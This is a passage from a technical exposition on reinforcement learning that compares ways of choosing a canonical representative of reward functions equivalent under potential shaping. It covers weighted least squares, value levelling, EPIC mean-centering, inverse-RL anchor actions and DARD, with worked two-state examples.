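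The weights can move the representative only so far. Each class in the two-state environment has six members that come from requiring zeros on two of the four transitions, although some of the six may coincide. A theorem of Ben-Tal and Teboulle on weighted least squares, which *Weighted projections and Riesz frames* reviews, implies that the representative is always an average of these six. The share of each pair of transitions is proportional to the product of their weights times the squared determinant of their two rows in G. For reward A, the three pairs that leave out "2 stay" all give A itself:

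| Zeros required on | Member of the class | Share, equal weights | Share, "2 stay" tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stay, 2 stay | (0, 1, 0, −2) | 1/20 | 3/32 |
| 1 move, 2 stay | (−1/2, 0, 0, −3/2) | 4/20 | 12/32 |
| 2 stay, 2 move | (−2, −3, 0, 0) | 1/20 | 3/32 |
| any other pair | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 14/20 | 14/32 |

Whatever the weights, the entry for staying in state 1 therefore lies between −2 and 0.

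If the weights on both stay transitions grow without limit, the representative approaches (0, 1, 0, −2), which gives both stay transitions zero reward. No finite weighting reaches this limit. Economists also set certain rewards to zero when they infer people's preferences from their choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) describes how the analyst picks an "anchor action" in each state and sets its reward to zero. In a well-known model of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine.

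### When two weightings agree

Two projections that remove the same subspace are equal exactly when their outputs form the same subspace. Under a weighting W, the outputs are the rewards R with GᵀWR = 0, which are the rewards perpendicular to every column of WG in the unweighted inner product. Weightings W₁ and W₂ therefore give the same projection exactly when the columns of W₁G and W₂G span the same subspace. Multiplying W₁G and W₂G on the left by W₁⁻¹ shows that this happens exactly when W₁⁻¹W₂ maps the shaping subspace to itself.

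Statisticians know this condition from regression, where the weights reflect how noisy each observation is. *A rigorous introduction to linear models* (2021) proves that ordinary and weighted least squares always give the same coefficients exactly when the weight matrix preserves the space spanned by the explanatory variables. Here, the potentials correspond to the coefficients. C. R. Rao was apparently the first to give necessary and sufficient conditions for such an agreement, in 1967 (Markiewicz, Puntanen and Styan, *The legend of the equality of OLSE and BLUE*, 2021). *Parameter-free conditions for equality of general ridge estimators under spatial error models* (2026) treats ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. Such a penalty would spoil canonicalization, because the fitted potential would remove only part of a shaping term.

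In regression, quite different weights can satisfy the condition. Potential shaping leaves much less room. Suppose that γ lies strictly between 0 and 1, that every state has a transition to itself, and that the graph of transitions is connected when we ignore the direction of the arrows. Let d(t) = w₂(t)/w₁(t) be the ratio of the two weights on transition t. If the weightings agree, then for every potential Φ there is a potential Ψ with

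d(t)[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] = γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s)

on every transition t from s to s′. On a transition from s to itself, both sides contain the factor γ − 1, so Ψ(s) = d(s)Φ(s), where d(s) is the ratio on that self-loop. Substituting this for a transition t between two different states gives

d(t)[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] = γd(s′)Φ(s′) − d(s)Φ(s).

Setting Φ to 1 at s and 0 at s′ shows that d(t) = d(s). Setting it to 0 at s and 1 at s′ shows that d(t) = d(s′), because γ isn't zero. The ratio is therefore the same at both ends of every transition. Since the graph is connected, the ratio is the same everywhere, so the two weightings are proportional.

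In such an environment, any change to the relative weights changes the representative of some reward. The argument fails without the self-loops. If the only transitions are from state 1 to state 2 and back, the agent has no choices, every reward is a shaping term, and the representative is zero under every weighting. The argument also fails at γ = 1, where staying put carries no shaping reward, so the weight of a self-loop has no effect.

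### The one-step case

At γ = 0, the shaping term is −Φ(s), which is the same for every transition out of s. Least squares therefore subtracts from each reward the weighted mean of the rewards for transitions out of the same state. With equal weights, reward A becomes (0, 0, 1/2, −1/2). Tripling the weight on "2 stay" raises the mean in state 2 from 1/2 to 3/4, and the result is (0, 0, 1/4, −3/4). Tripling the weights of both transitions out of state 2 leaves the mean at 1/2, so the result is the same as with equal weights.

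The general condition confirms this. The shaping subspace now consists of the functions of s alone, and multiplying by the ratio d(t) maps this subspace to itself exactly when d(t) depends only on s. Two weightings therefore give the same representative when they have the same relative weights within each state, however they divide the total among states.

A reward model that scores single answers to prompts is a one-step case. The prompt is the state and the answer is the action, and adding a number to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change which answer is best. Suppose two answers to a prompt score 3 and 1. With equal weights, the mean is 2, and subtracting it gives scores of 1 and −1. If the answers are instead weighted by how common they are, and the first is three times as common as the second, the mean is 2.5 and the scores become 0.5 and −1.5, regardless of how often the prompt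 itself occurs.

In the example from Liu and colleagues, two actions lead from one state to a dead end. With weights w₁ and w₂, the representative is Δ(w₂, −w₁)/(w₁ + w₂), where Δ is the first action's reward minus the second's. Equal weights centre the rewards around zero. As the weight on the second action grows, the representative approaches (Δ, 0).

### A closed form for product weights

For one family of weightings, simple averages replace the system of linear equations. Let the list of transitions contain every triple (s, a, s′), and let the weight of a triple be p(s)q(a)p(s′), where p is a probability distribution over states and q is one over actions. The weight is then the probability of drawing the triple when s, a and s′ are independent and both states come from p. Define three averages under this distribution:

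- r(s), the mean reward of transitions that leave s
- c(s), the mean reward of transitions that enter s
- m, the mean reward overall.

The projection adds the shaping term of some potential Ψ, where Ψ = −Φ. In the representative, the mean reward leaving a state x is r(x) + γM − Ψ(x), where M is the mean of Ψ. The mean reward entering x is c(x) + γΨ(x) − M. The divergence at x is zero when the first of these equals γ times the second:

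r(x) + γM − Ψ(x) = γc(x) + γ²Ψ(x) − γM.

Collecting terms gives (1 + γ²)Ψ(x) = r(x) − γc(x) + 2γM. Averaging both sides over x gives (1 + γ²)M = (1 − γ)m + 2γM, so M = m/(1 − γ), and therefore

Ψ(s) = [ r(s) − γc(s) + 2γm/(1 − γ) ] / (1 + γ²).

In the two-state environment, each ordered pair of states has exactly one transition, so equal weights make s and s′ independent. The derivation uses only this independence and the shared distribution p. For reward A, r and c are both 0 in state 1 and 1/2 in state 2, and m is 1/4. The formula gives Ψ(1) = (1/2)/(5/4) = 2/5 and Ψ(2) = (1/2 − 1/4 + 1/2)/(5/4) = 3/5. These are the potentials from the linear system with their signs reversed.

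The formula takes little compute, but it requires a reward for every triple, including impossible ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent moves one square at a time. With four actions there are 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 triples, but fewer than 400 can occur. Uniform product weights would therefore put about 99% of the total weight on impossible triples.

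### Where the weights can come from

Weighting all possible transitions equally requires neither data nor a policy, and Jenner and colleagues grant that it is a fairly natural choice when there are finitely many states. But the resulting representative depends on how the designer describes the environment. Suppose that a controller has three buttons that all keep the agent in state 2. The list of transitions then contains "2 stay" three times, so weighting its entries equally has the same effect as listing "2 stay" once and tripling its weight. This changes the representative even though the task is the same.

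Jenner and colleagues point out that equal weighting doesn't work for continuous states, because a uniform density depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, if a robot's state is its distance from a target, between 1 and 100 metres, a uniform density over distance puts 9% of the weight below 10 metres, while a uniform density over the logarithm of distance puts 50% there.

Frequencies in a data set avoid this problem, since renaming states or changing coordinates doesn't alter which transitions were recorded. They also suit fitting by sampling. But the representative then depends on what the data cover. If one laboratory's data contain all four transitions equally often and another's contain "2 stay" three times as often as each other transition, their representatives of the same reward A will lie 0.48 apart in unweighted length. Two rewards can therefore be compared only if both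 are projected with the same weights.

Poor coverage causes larger errors in methods that need averages over all pairs of states. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested the mean-centering used by the EPIC distance on eight states with one action. Each reward was 1 on every transition plus a random shaping term, so all the rewards were equivalent and should have had the same canonical value. Over 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of that value on one transition was 0 when the sample contained every transition, 2.84 when about 33% of the transitions were missing, and 7.36 when about 77% were. The closed form for product weights can have the same kind of error. Least squares on the sampled transitions would have returned exactly 0 on each of them in every simulation, because a constant reward plus a shaping term is a shaping term.

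A policy's occupancy measure concentrates the weight on the transitions the agent makes. Liu and colleagues approximate this by refitting their potential to each new batch from the current policy, so the representative changes as the policy changes during training. The representative also depends on where episodes start. If an agent picks actions at random and starts in each state equally often, all four transitions get equal weight, but if it always starts in state 1, the transitions out of state 1 together get three quarters of the weight.

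As a policy becomes less random, on-policy weights can reduce the reward on every transition it makes to zero. The best policy for reward A from state 1 is to move once and then stay, with occupancy measure (0, 1, 1, 0). Two potentials can fit the two transitions with nonzero weight exactly, so the projection gives (−1/2, 0, 0, −3/2). The transitions the agent makes have reward zero, and those it avoids have negative reward. Any deterministic policy in a deterministic environment also gets zero reward on every transition it makes, whatever the original reward, because each state it visits contributes one transition and one potential.

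### Zero weights and unvisited states

That last example gave two transitions zero weight, but an inner product requires every weight to be positive. Jenner and colleagues instead remove unwanted transitions from the list. In their extension to infinite spaces, they keep every transition but give the impossible ones measure zero, and they treat two rewards that differ only on a set of measure zero as the same.

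The projection may still be valid if a transition on the list has weight zero. If "2 stay" has weight zero, the other three transitions determine both potentials. The fitted potential for reward A is zero, so A is its own representative. But the weighted length of A is also zero, so a distance that used these weights would not distinguish A from a reward that is zero everywhere, even though A gives the agent a reason to prefer state 2.

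A more serious problem arises when the potential of an unvisited state is undetermined. An agent that starts in state 1 and always stays there provides data on only one transition. For reward A, this requires Φ(1) = 0 but does not constrain Φ(2). The result is (0, −Φ(2)/2, 1 + Φ(2)/2, Φ(2)), where Φ(2) can take any value.

*Weighted generalized inverses, oblique projections and least squares problems* allows such zero weights and breaks ties by choosing the solution smallest under a second norm. Applied to the potential, this rule sets Φ(2) to zero and returns A. However, the rule isn't a canonicalization on the full list of transitions. Giving state 2 a potential of 1 turns A into the equivalent reward (0, 1/2, 1/2, −1). The only visited transition still has reward zero, so the rule again sets Φ(2) to zero and returns this reward unchanged.

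Minimizing the remaining reward instead of the potential solves the problem. Among the potentials that best fit the visited transitions, this method chooses the one that leaves the smallest sum of squared rewards on the unvisited transitions. In the example, Φ(2) = −1/3, and both A and its shaped version become (0, 1/6, 5/6, −1/3). Giving every unvisited transition the same positive weight and letting that weight go to zero leads to the same result. With a neural network, a reward and its shaped version are not guaranteed to get the same representative, because the network extrapolates the missing potentials from the states in the data.

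### On-policy weights and temporal-difference error

The least-squares fit has a close relative in the training of value functions. A value function V predicts the return that a policy will earn from each state. Its temporal-difference error, or TD error, on a transition is

R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s),

the amount by which one observed step disagrees with the prediction. This is R plus the shaping term of V, so the TD errors of any value function form a reward equivalent to R. Setting V = −Φ, the projection finds the V whose TD errors have the smallest weighted sum of squares. If the weights are the policy's normalized occupancy measure, that sum is the policy's mean squared TD error.

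The minimizer is generally not the policy's true value function. If the agent picks actions at random and starts in each state equally often, all four weights are 1/4 and the projection gives V = (2/5, 3/5). The true values satisfy V(1) = (V(1) + V(2))/4 and V(2) = 1/2 + (V(1) + V(2))/4, so they are 1/4 and 3/4.

| | Projection | True value function |
|---|---|---|
| V(1), V(2) | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.25, 0.75 |
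| TD errors | −0.2, −0.1, 0.7, −0.4 | −0.125, 0.125, 0.625, −0.625 |
| Mean squared TD error | 0.175 | 0.203 |
| Part due to Bellman error | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Part due to variance | 0.1525 | 0.203 |

The Bellman error of a state is the average TD error over the possible transitions from that state. Only the true value function makes it zero in every state. The mean squared TD error equals the mean squared Bellman error plus the average variance of the TD errors within each state. The projection leaves some Bellman error because moving V(1) and V(2) closer together reduces the variance term by more than it increases the Bellman error term.

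Kang proves the corresponding identity for functions that assign a value to each action in each state, and stresses that the variance term doesn't vanish with more data. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the double-sampling problem. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) traces it to the difference between the average of a square and the square of an average. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) explains that the bias comes from using one sample to estimate both factors of the squared average. Sampling two independent next states for the same state and action would remove the bias, but recorded data rarely contain both.

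*Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that deterministic systems don't need the second sample, which is true when the value function takes the action as an input. A potential depends only on the state, so random action choices also add variance, and the two answers differ here even though the environment is deterministic. If the policy is also deterministic, the two answers agree on the states it visits. For the policy that moves once and then stays, the fitted V is (1, 2), the policy's true value function.

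The variance term is a bias to correct when estimating values, but when choosing a canonical reward it is part of the length that the projection is supposed to minimize. Because the two goals call for different potentials, replacing the fitted potential with a trained value network gives a different canonicalization, value levelling, rather than the shortest representative.

### A decomposition with the discount in a different place

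Zhang, Tang and Lan (2026), in *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics*, also project TD errors by least squares, with a policy's occupancy measure as the weights. They want to handle non-Markov environments, where what happens next depends on more than the current state and action. They call a function on transitions a "1-cochain", a term from topology. The projection splits the TD errors into an "integrable" part, which comes from a function u on states, and a perpendicular residual. Their algorithm, HodgeFlow Policy Search, trains a value network on the integrable part alone and treats the size of the residual as a sign of how far the data depart from a Markov model.

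In one test, they gave the agent an extra action that repeated its last command, which it couldn't observe. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, their algorithm reached an average final return of 145.6. DQN, a standard algorithm without memory, reached 10.1, and DRQN, a version of DQN with memory, reached 169.1. On a pendulum task, the final returns were −106.2 for their algorithm, −593.5 for DQN and −235.8 for DRQN.

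The method looks like the projection that removes shaping, but its operator is

(du)(s, a, s′) = u(s′) − γu(s).

The operator u(s′) − γu(s) discounts the current state's term, whereas potential shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), discounts the next state's term. The two operators coincide at γ = 1. For γ strictly between 0 and 1, on a connected graph with a self-loop at every state, the only rewards that both can produce are constants. To see this, suppose that γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = u(s′) − γu(s) on every transition. Applying this to the self-loops gives u = −Φ, and substituting that into the other transitions gives Φ(s′) = Φ(s).

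Removing the integrable part of a reward can therefore change the task. In the two-state environment, a potential of 1 in state 2 gives the shaping term (0, 1/2, −1/2, −1), under which all policies with the same starting state earn the same return. Subtracting that term's equal-weight projection onto the outputs of d leaves (0.45, 0.15, −0.45, −0.15). The gain from leaving state 1 is then −1.2 and the gain from leaving state 2 is 1.2, so the agent has a reason to prefer state 1.

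The placement of the discount also affects the use that Zhang and colleagues propose for their residual, which they don't present as a canonical reward. For the randomly acting agent, the TD errors of the true value function average zero in each state, so ordinary TD learning would leave the values unchanged on average. The integrable part of these errors is (−0.15, 0.45, 0.15, −0.45), which averages 0.15 in state 1 and −0.15 in state 2, so an update based on it would move correct values away from the truth. The residual is also nonzero, although the environment is Markov. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random transitions and rewards contribute to the residual, and here the agent's random actions are enough to make it nonzero.

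Moving the discount to the next state's term would turn the decomposition into the projection that removes shaping. The residual would then be the shortest representative of R for every value function V, because TD errors differ from R only by a shaping term. It would measure the part of the reward that distinguishes between policies and give no information about the accuracy of V.

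## Fixed averages and reference policies: oblique projections

Potential shaping leaves one number free in each state, so one linear condition per state is enough to pick a representative. For example, a designer can require that staying earns nothing, or that the rewards for leaving each state average to zero. These rules need no weighting of transitions and take little computation, because one of them has a closed form that consists of averages and the others reuse value estimates that reinforcement learning programs already compute. Their outputs can also be easier to read than the shortest representative, because each number is a comparison of an action with a known default. However, these rules do not guarantee that the representative is the shortest or that errors in the reward never grow.

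### The formula for any set of conditions

Let B be a matrix with one row per state and one column per transition, and let the conditions on the representative be that B times it equals zero. The representative of R has the form R − GΦ, so the potential must satisfy

BGΦ = BR.

The matrix BG has one row and one column per state. If it has an inverse, then Φ = (BG)⁻¹BR, and subtracting GΦ from R leaves CR, where

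C = I − G(BG)⁻¹B.

As with least squares, CG = 0, so C is a projection that removes every shaping term. Also, BC = 0, so every output satisfies the conditions. BG is invertible exactly when only the zero potential produces a shaping term that satisfies the conditions. A badly chosen condition can make BG non-invertible. For example, requiring the gain from leaving state 1 to be zero would fail because shaping can't change that gain.

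The formula covers every projection that removes exactly the shaping terms, because every complement of the shaping subspace can be defined by |S| linear conditions. Least squares corresponds to B = GᵀW. A projection is oblique under a given weighting if some of its outputs are not perpendicular to the shaping subspace.

Suppose that in the two-state environment the two rewards for leaving each state must average to zero. The rows of B are (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), and the equations for reward A are

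−(3/4)Φ(1) + (1/4)Φ(2) = 0

(1/4)Φ(1) − (3/4)Φ(2) = 1/2.

Their solution is Φ(1) = −1/4 and Φ(2) = −3/4, and subtracting the shaping term gives (−1/8, 1/8, 5/8, −5/8). The table compares this reward with three other representatives of the same class.

| Condition in each state | Representative of reward A | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular to shaping, equal weights | (−1/5, −1/10, 7/10, −2/5) | 0.7 |
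| Average of the two rewards is zero | (−1/8, 1/8, 5/8, −5/8) | 0.8125 |
| Reward for moving is zero | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Reward for staying is zero | (0, 1, 0, −2) | 5 |

### Value levelling

Each of the last three conditions in the table requires that some fixed policy μ, the reference policy, has a mean reward of zero in every state. The policy picks actions at random in one case, always moves in another, and always stays in the last.

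For a condition of this form, the row of B for state s contains the probability that μ makes each transition out of s. Let P_μ be the matrix of probabilities of going from one state to another under μ. The mean shaping reward in state s is γ times the expected potential of the next state, minus Φ(s), so BG = γP_μ − I. This matrix has an inverse for γ below 1. Write r_μ for the vector BR, which lists the policy's mean rewards. The equation for the potential becomes γP_μΦ − Φ = r_μ, and substituting V = −Φ gives

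V = r_μ + γP_μV.

This is the Bellman equation, and its only solution is the value function of μ. The projection is therefore

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is value levelling. Under the new reward, the reference policy has value zero in every state.

Requiring zero value is equivalent to requiring zero mean reward. If V is zero everywhere, the Bellman equation reduces to r_μ = 0. Conversely, if r_μ = 0, then V = 0 solves the Bellman equation, and it is the only solution.

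When transitions are deterministic, R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) is the return from taking action a in state s and following μ afterwards. Subtracting V(s) gives the advantage of the action, which is how much higher this return is than that of following μ from the start. In the example, moving out of state 1 and then acting at random gives a return 1/8 higher than acting at random throughout, and moving out of state 2 gives one 5/8 lower. A designer can check these numbers against intuition more easily than the entries of the shortest representative. When transitions are random, the output also depends on which next state happens to occur, so only its average over next states is the advantage. The version that Skalse and colleagues call Value-Adjusted Levelling takes this average, which removes next-state redistribution as well as shaping.

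Skalse and colleagues also point out that V can come from a different environment than the one in which the agent will act. Shaping lowers every policy's value function by Φ whatever the dynamics, so computing V in a simpler environment with the same states and discount factor still gives a canonicalization. The outputs are then advantages in the simpler environment.

The amount of computation depends on what the designer already has. In a small environment, exact value levelling requires solving a linear system with one unknown per state, the same size as the system for least squares. In a large one, Skalse and colleagues suggest training a neural network to predict the values of the reference policy, which must stay fixed throughout. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that policy evaluation is iterative and can take as much computation as learning a policy, which direct comparison of rewards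 was supposed to avoid. This objection matters when someone must train a new value network for every reward, but less so when a value estimate for the reference policy already exists or the designer picks an environment in which the values are easy to compute.

### Mean-centering

One such environment makes the values almost free. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, wanted a canonical reward that doesn't depend on the dynamics, because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment. They fix a distribution p over states and a distribution q over actions. Let r(s) be the mean reward for leaving s when the action comes from q and the next state comes from p, and let m be the mean of r(s) when s also comes from p. The canonicalization in their EPIC distance is

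C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γr(s′) − r(s) − γm.

Raising the potential of s lowers both R(s, a, s′) and r(s) by the same amount, so the changes cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way. The term −γm removes the remaining constant, which depends on the average potential.

This is value levelling in an imaginary environment where the next state always comes from p, whatever the agent does. Let the reference policy choose actions from q. Since every step leads to a fresh draw from p, its value function is

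V(s) = r(s) + γM,

where M is the average of V under p. Averaging both sides gives M = m + γM, so M = m/(1 − γ). Putting this V into the value-levelling formula gives

R(s, a, s′) + γr(s′) − r(s) + (γ² − γ)m/(1 − γ),

and the last term simplifies to −γm.

Mean-centering needs a reward even for triples that the two-state environment does not allow, such as staying in state 1 and arriving in state 2. Suppose that the reward depends only on the current and next states. With uniform p and q, reward A has r(1) = 0, r(2) = 1/2 and m = 1/4, and the formula gives (−1/8, 1/8, 5/8, −5/8). Value levelling with random actions gives the same result, because random actions lead to each state half the time from either starting state, as mean-centering assumes here. With unequal action probabilities, the chance of reaching each state would depend on the current state, and the two rules would usually differ.

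Mean-centering omits the mean reward for entering each state, which appears in the closed form for orthogonal projection under product weights. This makes the formula simpler, but the resulting reward function has a larger norm.

Exact mean-centering takes one pass over all the triples and doesn't require solving a linear system. In large environments, sample estimates replace the exact averages. For N transitions to canonicalize and N sampled state-action pairs, Nyanhongo and colleagues put the number of operations on the order of N², or about a million for N = 1,000.

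When p and q are broad, an error in the reward of a single transition has little effect on mean-centering's correction term. Gleave and colleagues prove that changing the reward of one transition (x, u, x′) by λ changes this term by at most λ(1 + γp(x))q(u)p(x′). With uniform distributions over 100 states and four actions, this bound is about 0.25% of λ. By contrast, if the reference policy always stays put and γ is 0.99, an error of λ in the reward for staying in one state changes that state's value by 100λ, and so changes the canonical reward for entering it by 99λ.

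The two states in the average m must have the same distribution. Nyanhongo and colleagues show that if the starting state and the next state come from different distributions, a residue of γ times the difference in average potential remains. The residue is the same on every transition, so a later step that ignores constants can remove it. Without such a step, equivalent rewards no longer have the same output.

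Independence from the dynamics can also be a weakness. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A reward model trained only on real movements is likely to give arbitrary outputs for such transitions, yet mean-centering includes them in its averages. Mean-centering is therefore easier to justify when someone has specified the reward on every triple than when the reward is learned from data.

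### Anchor actions and other normalizations

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who infer a reward from observed behaviour, face the same choice of representative. The anchor action from the economic models, such as replacing a bus engine, is value levelling with a reference policy that always takes that action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalizes this to any condition of the form

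Σₐ μ(a|s)R(s, a) = g(s) in every state s,

where μ is a reference policy and g is a function the analyst chooses. The rewards here depend only on state and action, so their shaping terms contain the expected potential of the next state. A policy that always takes the same action gives the anchor rule, and the anchor can differ between states. A uniform μ with g = 0 makes the rewards in each state sum to zero. One can also prescribe the value of the reference policy instead of its reward: by the Bellman equation, V = h is the same condition as g = h − γP_μh.

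If g isn't zero, the rule is no longer linear. Solving for the potential gives

C(R) + G(BG)⁻¹g,

which is the output of the linear rule plus a fixed shaping term. Setting g to 1 in every state, for example, simply adds 1 to every entry. The representatives still contain one member of each class, and the difference between any two of them doesn't depend on g.

The paper's method, GenPQR, assumes that the observed agent chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its long-run value, which includes a bonus for random behaviour. Then the logarithm of the agent's policy π is itself a reward that explains the behaviour, and every other reward that explains it differs from this one by shaping. To normalize this reward, GenPQR first estimates the policy with a classifier. It then estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a and following μ afterwards, with log π(a|s)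 − g(s) as the reward. The normalized reward is Q(s, a), minus its average under μ, plus g(s). *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to define the reward that it carries from one environment to another.

For example, suppose an agent moves with probability 3/4 in state 1 and stays with probability 3/4 in state 2. The logarithms of its action probabilities form the reward (ln 1/4, ln 3/4, ln 3/4, ln 1/4), whose gains from leaving states 1 and 2 are 2 ln 3 and −2 ln 3. Different projections give different representatives of this reward, which fit the behaviour equally well. With staying as the anchor, the representative is (0, 2.20, 0, −2.20), so the agent appears to value entering state 2 and to dislike leaving it. With a uniform reference policy, it is (−0.55, 0.55, 0.55, −0.55), which spreads the preference over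 all four transitions.

An anchor is useful in practice only if the data contain it often enough. GenPQR's predecessor, DeepPQR, estimates values only from transitions where the agent took the anchor action, while GenPQR uses all transitions. In a simulation with 200 trajectories, where the anchor action made up 16% of the data, the mean squared error in the reward was 2.60 for DeepPQR and 0.91 for GenPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common anchor, the errors were 0.70 and 0.60. When the number of actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

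The choice of condition also affected GenPQR's error. In a simulation with 20 actions, a separate sample recorded states and outcomes but not actions, which is enough to estimate the observed policy's mean reward in each state. Using that mean as g and the observed policy as μ reduced the error from 0.443 with the anchor to 0.210 with 5,000 trajectories in the extra sample. The true reward satisfied both conditions exactly, so the improvement came from the additional data.

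Any valid normalization will do for choosing a canonical reward, because nobody claims that the original reward satisfied it. But an analyst who wants to recover a person's actual reward needs a normalization that the reward actually satisfies. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) suggest that domain knowledge can guide the choice. For example, an outside option may reasonably have zero immediate reward. They also show that differences in value between policies under the same dynamics need no normalization, because the logarithm of the observed policy already determines them.

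### Why no weighting makes these rules orthogonal

Under equal weights, mean-centering turns reward A into a longer reward than least squares does. If γ is above 0 and there are at least two states, no weighting makes the mean-centered version the shortest for every reward. Let p and q give positive probability to every state and action, as EPIC requires, and let x and y be two different states and a any action. Let D be the reward that is 1/p(x) on the transition (y, a, x), −1/p(y) on the transition (y, a, y), and zero everywhere else. The mean reward for transitions from y is q(a)(1 − 1) = 0, so mean-centering leaves D unchanged.

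Now give state x the potential 1 and every other state the potential 0. The shaping term is γ on (y, a, x) and 0 on (y, a, y). Its inner product with D is therefore

γw(y, a, x)/p(x),

which is positive for any positive weight. D is an output of mean-centering that is not perpendicular to shaping, so the projection is not orthogonal. In the two-state environment, (−1, 1, 0, 0) is such an output. Its inner product with the column of G for state 2 is half the weight of "1 move".

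Both assumptions are necessary. At γ = 0, mean-centering subtracts the average reward in each state, and this projection is orthogonal if the weights within each state are proportional to q(a)p(s′). With one state, shaping can only add a constant, and subtracting the average is again an orthogonal projection if the weights are proportional to q(a).

A similar argument applies to value levelling for rewards on state-action pairs. Suppose that the reference policy μ tries every action and γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Choose two actions a and b in a state y, and let D be 1/μ(a|y) on the first, −1/μ(b|y) on the second, and zero elsewhere. Value levelling leaves D unchanged because its mean under μ is zero. If the projection is orthogonal under weights w, then for every potential Φ

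[w(y, a)/μ(a|y)] × [γE(Φ(s′)|y, a) − Φ(y)] = [w(y, b)/μ(b|y)] × [γE(Φ(s′)|y, b) − Φ(y)].

A constant potential of 1 makes both right-hand brackets equal to γ − 1, so the two ratios of weight to probability must be equal. Cancelling these equal ratios gives E(Φ(s′)|y, a) = E(Φ(s′)|y, b) for every Φ, so the two actions must lead to the same distribution over next states. Value levelling can therefore be orthogonal only if no action affects where the agent goes next, in which case there is nothing to plan. If that holds, shaping adds the same amount to the reward of every action in a state, so weights proportional to μ(a|s) within each state make value levelling orthogonal. The imaginary environment behind mean-centering meets this condition, but EPIC's rewards also depend on the next state, and the proof for mean-centering uses that dependence.

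An anchor rule fails to be orthogonal for a simpler reason. A reward that is nonzero only on one non-anchor action satisfies the rule but has a nonzero inner product with every nonzero constant reward, and constant rewards are shaping terms.

### Inner products with cross-terms

These results concern inner products that assign one weight to each transition. A more general inner product can also contain cross-terms, which multiply the reward on one transition by the reward on another. With this freedom, every projection is orthogonal. Given a projection C, define

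⟨R, Q⟩ = (CR)·(CQ) + (R − CR)·(Q − CQ),

where the dot denotes the ordinary inner product with equal weights. The length of R is zero only if both CR and R − CR are zero, so this is a valid inner product. If D is an output of C and F is a shaping term, then CF = 0 and D − CD = 0, so both products vanish and D is perpendicular to F.

For mean-centering in the two-state environment, the resulting squared length is one eighth of

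11r₁² + 7r₂² + 11r₃² + 7r₄² + 2r₁r₂ − 6r₁r₃ − 2r₁r₄ − 2r₂r₃ + 2r₂r₄ + 2r₃r₄.

By this measure, the mean-centered representative of reward A has a squared length of 0.8125, and the least-squares representative has one of 0.925. Each is the shortest member of the class under its own inner product.

Calling a canonicalization orthogonal therefore means little unless one specifies which inner products are allowed. Skalse and colleagues describe the minimal canonicalization for the L2 norm as orthogonal and the others as non-orthogonal, which is correct for that norm. Allowing only inner products with one weight per transition is a reasonable choice, though geometry alone doesn't require it. The weights can then represent how often a transition occurs or how much it matters, whereas it is hard to say what fact about a task the term −6r₁r₃ would represent.

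### DARD and the limits of local averages

DARD, the method of Wulfe and colleagues, tries to keep the simplicity of mean-centering while avoiding unrealistic transitions. It replaces draws from a fixed distribution with draws from a model of the dynamics:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here A is a random action, S′ is a possible next state after s, and S″ is a possible next state after s′. The formula gives the same output for all equivalent rewards because, after shaping, the potentials of s and s′ cancel as in mean-centering, and the last term cancels the leftover potentials of S′ and S″.

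In mean-centering, the last term is a constant, so it can't take a reward out of its class. In DARD, the last term depends jointly on s and s′. Skalse and colleagues point out that a shaping term can't have this joint dependence in general, since it must be the sum of a function of s and a matching function of s′. DARD's output may therefore lie outside the class of its input, and applying DARD a second time may change the reward again.

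The two-state environment shows both defects. Suppose the reward depends only on the two states and the random action is always to stay, so S′ = s and S″ = s′. The last term is then −γR(s, a, s′), so DARD subtracts half the original reward along with the shaping. Reward A becomes (0, 1/2, 0, −1), whose gains of 1/2 and −1 are half the correct ones. A second application gives (0, 1/4, 0, −1/2), and further applications shrink the reward towards zero.

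Wulfe and colleagues recommend an action distribution that covers all the actions, but the rule still fails with such a distribution. If the agent stays with probability 3/4, with separate draws after s and after s′, the rule turns reward A into (−1/32, 9/32, 11/32, −27/32). The gains are then 11/16 and −25/16, which are not proportional to reward A's gains of 1 and −2, so the output ranks some policies differently from reward A. Applying the rule again changes the output to about (−0.004, 0.176, 0.277, −0.668).

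The last term can also use impossible transitions, because S″ follows s′ and not S′. When the action is always to stay, DARD's output for "1 move" depends on the reward for choosing to stay in state 1 but arriving in state 2. Raising that reward by 10 would lower the output by 5, although no agent could collect it. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say that such transitions are still much closer to realistic ones than those in EPIC.

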